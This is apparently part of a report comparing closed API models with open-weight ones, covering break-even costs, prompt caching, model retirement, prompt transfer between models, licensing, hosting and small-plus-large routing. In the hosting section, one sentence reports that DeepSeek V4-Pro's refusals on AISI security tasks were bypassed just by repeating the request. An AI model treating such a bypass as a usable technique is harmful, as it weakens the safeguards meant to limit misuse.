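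The strongest closed models don't accept training, so a builder who wants to train should also compare open-weight models with the closed models that do. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the newest Gemini model that customers can tune, scored 157 on Epoch AI's general index, 12 points below the leaders in October. If the best open model was the usual 8 points behind the leaders, it would have been about 4 points ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

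### When owning the model pays

An API charges per task and nothing up front. A company that trains and runs its own model pays a fixed cost F for staff, data and training, and then usually less per task. Write $c_{\text{API}}$ and $c_{\text{own}}$ for the two costs per task. After n tasks the API has cost $n\,c_{\text{API}}$ and the company's own model $F + n\,c_{\text{own}}$. The totals are equal at

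$$n^* = \frac{F}{c_{\text{API}} - c_{\text{own}}}.$$

Take a task with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so the task costs $0.08 + $0.04 = $0.12. F varies widely between companies. Suppose it is $500,000 for the first year and that the trained model then costs $0.01 per task. With the standard prices OpenAI listed in September for the GPT-6 models, the break-even volumes are:

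| Closed model that the company would replace | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost per task | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $0.15 | 3.6 million tasks |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.12 | 4.5 million tasks |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.03 | 25 million tasks |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.0015 | Never |

A company that replaces Fable 5.2 with an open-weight model needs to run about 12,500 tasks a day to break even within a year. At the volume Intercom's Fin handles, it would break even in under three weeks, if each conversation counted as one task. A company replacing GPT-6 Luna would never break even, because the API costs less per task than the company's own servers. The right comparison is therefore with the cheapest closed model that does the job well enough, which may not be the one the company uses now.

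The $0.01 cost per task also holds only when the servers are fully loaded. A machine that rents for $30 an hour and can handle 3,000 tasks an hour costs $0.01 per task at full load and $0.10 at a tenth of that load. The rent comes to about $263,000 a year, even if the machine is idle. If the company counts the rent as a fixed cost, the break-even volume against Fable 5.2 rises to about 6.4 million tasks.

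Long agent jobs reach the break-even point much sooner. AISI compared costs on security tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, while Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The company would recover its $500,000 after about 41,000 tasks with the first pair's saving of $12.22 per task, or after about 55,000 with the second pair's saving of $9.05.

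But those are the prices that DeepSeek and Z.ai advertise for their own APIs, so a customer could get the saving by calling a hosted open-weight model, with no F. The comparison also leaves out every task that the cheaper model sometimes failed. The cost of building one's own service has to be justified by what training adds, or by control over the data and the model. The best open-weight models aren't always cheap. Moonshot charges $2 and $10 per million tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison notes that this is the same price as GPT-6.1 Sol and half that of Opus 5.5.

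API price cuts raise the break-even volume. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research finding that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. When Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, it cut the price by 20%, from $10 and $50 to $8 and $40, which raised the break-even volume in the example from 3.6 to 4.5 million tasks. A company that has already spent F can't get it back when the API becomes cheaper.

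### What long prompts and repeated samples cost

The cost of long prompts, a common argument for training, is easy to overestimate. Sending a 2,000-token prompt with a million calls uses two billion input tokens. Without caching, the customer pays full price for all of them. With prompt caching, the provider stores its processed version of text that many requests begin with, and charges less for reading it again:

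| Model | 2,000-token prompt, a million calls, no caching | Same prompt read from the cache |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $16,000 | $400 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $4,000 | $400 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $200 | $20 |

Writing text to the cache costs more than sending it as ordinary input. On GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $12.50 per million tokens instead of $10. On its 2025 price list, Anthropic charged 1.25 times the input price for a five-minute cache and twice the input price for a one-hour cache. A million calls spread evenly over a month arrive 2.6 seconds apart. If the 1.25 multiplier still applies, rewriting the cache every five minutes all month would add only about $170 on Fable 5.2. A customer using the five-minute cache whose calls come more than five minutes apart would pay the higher write price each time and save nothing.

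Agents resend the rules at every turn, so the cost grows quickly. For a million 50-turn jobs on Fable 5.2, the rules alone would cost $800,000 without caching and $20,000 with it. Caching therefore removes most of the cost argument for moving rules into the weights, as long as the harness leaves the beginning of the prompt unchanged.

Repeated samples cost far more, because caching doesn't lower the cost of output. If each answer is 1,000 tokens long, the output for a million questions costs $40,000 on Fable 5.2 with one answer per question and $320,000 with eight. The cached prompt adds $3,200 to the $320,000. Hidden reasoning increases both totals.

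If the harness has a good checker, eight answers from a cheaper model may be a better buy than one from Fable. Eight answers to each of a million questions cost $80,000 on GPT-6 Sol and $4,000 on GPT-6 Luna. The Luna price is a tenth of the price of one Fable answer per question.

Sampling several attempts per task also favours owning a model. If a task needs eight attempts with either model, the cost per task rises eightfold for both, and the break-even volume against Fable 5.2 falls from 4.5 million tasks to about 570,000.

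### When the provider retires the model

The provider of a closed model decides when to retire it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants such as chat or coding versions, and as little as two weeks for previews. It may give less notice for safety or legal reasons. It announced the retirement of the original GPT-5 exactly six months ahead, and the model will have been available for 16 months.

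A provider may suggest a replacement model that is itself close to retirement. OpenAI set 28 September 2026 as the end date for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and suggested GPT-5.4 mini or GPT-5 mini instead. GPT-5 mini will be retired on 11 December, so a customer who switched to it on the last day would have to switch again after ten and a half weeks.

Customers who move to another model have to test their prompts again and may have to search for new ones. They should keep the test examples and graders in their own files. OpenAI scheduled Evals, its service for testing prompts on graded examples, to shut down on 30 November 2026 and pointed customers to another tool, Promptfoo.

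Downloaded weights avoid the problem, and AISI lists this among the benefits of open models. A bank that has to explain a decision two years later, or a laboratory that wants to repeat an experiment, can run exactly the same model again. If a hosting service drops an open model, a customer who has the weights can take them to another host. However, a frozen model falls further behind newer ones each month.

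### Whether a prompt survives the move

The evidence on moving prompts between models is mixed. GEPA's prompts carried over in one case, but the gains that Marchenko and Somov tested did not. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) provides a fuller comparison on correcting English learners' grammar without rewriting their sentences.

They started every model with the same prompt, which had eight worked examples and a list of 25 kinds of error. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 then looked at a model's mistakes, changed one thing at a time and kept a change only if the score rose, with occasional guidance from a researcher. It assessed about a hundred candidates per model. The score combines precision P, the share of the model's corrections that are right, with recall R, the share of errors that it corrects, and gives precision more weight:

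$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,P R}{0.25\,P + R}.$$

Karpo and Chernodub then ran each finished prompt on all four models:

| Prompt | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 50.7 | 55.8 | 57.6 | 55.2 |
| Tuned for Qwen3 8B | 52.3 | 54.9 | 58.5 | 56.7 |
| Tuned for GPT-4.1 mini | 42.2 | 57.4 | 58.0 | 58.2 |
| Tuned for Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.5 | 57.0 | 59.5 | 58.2 |
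| Tuned for Gemini 3 Flash | 23.6 | 54.1 | 58.4 | 59.0 |

Every model did best with its own prompt. When the three commercial models used each other's prompts, they beat the starting prompt in five of six cases, but by at most three points. On the open-weight Qwen3 8B, all three borrowed prompts made results worse. With the Gemini prompt, it corrected only 7% of the errors, although 61% of its corrections were right. It apparently made so few corrections because the Gemini prompt includes a list of things to leave alone, which the small model applied too broadly.

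Part of Qwen's loss may come from batch size. Karpo and Chernodub ran the commercial models' prompts on batches of 15 sentences, but Qwen3 8B works best with 5. They also ran each combination only once, on the same examples they had used to choose the prompts, which inflates the scores of models running their own prompts.

When a model is about to retire, its customers usually move to a newer or stronger one from the same company. Karpo and Chernodub have some evidence on this move, because they gave each provider's stronger model the prompt tuned on its cheaper one. On a separate test, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 62.6 to 67.1 and GPT-5.4 from 64.0 to 65.5, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 66.0 to 65.8. On their main test, a closed model with a good prompt did about as well as a fine-tuned open-weight one. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.3, which was 0.4 points below the best fine-tuned single model,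 a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion weights.

These results show that reusing a prompt on a new model without testing it is unsafe, particularly if the new model is much smaller. A builder can compare the old prompt with a short, plain one on the new model, and run a new prompt search only if neither is good enough.

### Data, licences and staff

Requests to a closed model send data outside the company, though contracts and special endpoints reduce the risk. OpenAI charges 10% more to process requests in a chosen region on its recent models, and charges the same premium on its endpoints for US government work. It will also sign the agreement that American health-privacy law requires for patient data, but only for eligible endpoints where it keeps no data or applies modified abuse monitoring. A company whose rules forbid sending data out at all needs weights it can run on its own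 machines. A hosted open-weight model doesn't satisfy such rules, because the host receives the data.

The licence determines what a company may do with an open-weight model. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) separates fully open models, released under a recognised open-source licence such as Apache or MIT, from models that only make their weights available. According to noze, GLM-5.2 has an MIT licence, which permits commercial use and modification. Other models have terms written by their developers, which a company's lawyers should read before it pays for training. Cursor, for example, had a commercial agreement for the base model of Composer 2.

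The largest open models also need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Maier puts K3.1 Pro in the same class. At one byte per weight, K3 fills 2.8 terabytes of memory, which takes at least 15 graphics cards with 192 gigabytes each. Processing customers' requests takes additional memory. Storing each weight in half a byte cuts the minimum to eight cards but may reduce quality. A model with eight billion weights fits on one ordinary card.

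A company that hosts an open-weight model also has to install updates, plan for busy hours, fix failures at night and test each new version. It has to deal with misuse too. Closed providers watch for abuse, block some requests and ban users, but AISI points out that nobody can enforce such measures on weights that anyone can download. A company that runs the model for its own customers controls access to its copy, so it can add monitoring, but it has to build that monitoring itself. A provider's safeguards can get in the way of legitimate security work, though. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only a few of AISI's tasks, and repeating the request was enough to get past the refusals.

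### Using both

A company doesn't have to choose one model for everything. A common design sends each task to a small trained model first and passes the difficult ones to a closed model. If $c_s$ is the small model's cost per task, $c_L$ the large model's and e the share of tasks passed on, the average cost is

$$c = c_s + e\,c_L.$$

Suppose the small model gets 85 of 100 tasks right. A checker flags 12 of its 15 wrong answers and, by mistake, 8 of its right ones, and the large model redoes those 20 tasks. It solves all 8 that the small model had right and 9 of the other 12, so the system gets 77 + 8 + 9 = 94 right. The large model alone would get about 96. If the small model costs $0.01 per task and the large model $0.12, the mixed system costs $3.40 for the 100 tasks and the large model alone costs $12.00.

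Whether this works depends on how many wrong answers the checker catches. If it caught only 3 of the 15, the other 12 would go to customers, and those mistakes can be expensive to fix. Checking is easy for some tasks, such as code with tests or a form whose totals must agree. For other tasks, the company needs a labelled sample to measure how many errors the checker misses.

The closed model can also do its part before the system goes into use. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this, called AReS, in *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*. They used image classification, where a model chooses which of a fixed set of labels fits a picture.

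Earlier methods for such services learn a pattern of changes to the input image that makes the service's answers more accurate. Outsiders can't calculate which changes would help, so these methods try random ones and compare the results, which takes an enormous number of calls. The user also has to keep paying for the service afterwards. AReS works differently:

1. It sends each training image to the service once and records the probability $p_{S,j}$ that the service gives to each label j.
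2. It takes a public image model, freezes it, adds one trainable layer on top and trains that layer to give similar probabilities $p_{L,j}$, by lowering $-\sum_j p_{S,j}\log p_{L,j}$.
3. It learns a pattern of changes to the input images for this local model, using the correct labels. The weights are available, so it can calculate exactly how to improve the pattern.
4. From then on, only the local model answers.

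The labels in step 1 don't have to be the ones the user wants. Zhang and colleagues used the service's general object labels to prepare a model that then learned to tell flowers apart.

One test of AReS used ten sets of images, with 16 labelled examples per category, and CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, as the service. CLIP alone averaged 57.2% accuracy, BlackVIP (the best earlier method) 62.9% and AReS 65.4%. BlackVIP made 754 million calls to the service, while AReS made about 20,000. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the service, AReS improved on GPT-4o alone by 27.8 points and BlackVIP by 0.7.

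The results varied widely between datasets. AReS raised accuracy on house numbers from 17.9% to 63.2% and on satellite images from 47.9% to 85.7%. But it scored lower than the plain service on food photographs (68.8% against 85.9%) and car models (43.2% against 65.2%), probably because the service already recognized those categories far better than a small local model could learn to from 16 examples each. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a variant that compares the service with the local model after step 2 and keeps using the service where it is better, which raised the average to 69.3%.

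None of this shows that the method would work for generating text. A classifier outputs a short list of probabilities, which a small model can imitate after one pass, but a contract summary or a long agent job has no such list. Companies train small language models on a larger model's answers, but that takes more data, and they should first check that the service's terms allow it.

### Which choice suits which situation

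| Situation | Choice it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The work is at the limit of what any model can do | The strongest closed model | Open-weight models trail by three to four months on general tests, and by more on security and private tests |
| A few thousand tasks a month | An API, for a closed or a hosted open-weight model | The company would never recover the fixed cost of training and hosting |
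| High volume, and a cheap closed model is already good enough | The cheap closed model | At prices like GPT-6 Luna's, the company's own servers may cost more per task |
| Millions of similar tasks a year on an expensive model, with results that are easy to check | A small trained model, with a closed model for hard cases | The volume covers the fixed cost, and the checker catches most of the small model's errors |
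| Rules forbid sending data outside | An open-weight model on the company's own machines | Neither a closed provider nor a hosting service then receives the data |
| The same model must still run years from now | Downloaded weights | OpenAI can retire a model on six months' notice |
| Methods that need token probabilities, activations or the weights | An open-weight model | The strongest closed models withhold them |
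| Nobody on staff can run servers | An API | The provider handles updates, failures and busy hours |
| Sorting images into categories that the service handles badly, with few labelled examples | A local model prepared with one pass through the service | AReS beat the plain service on most such sets and needed no calls afterwards |
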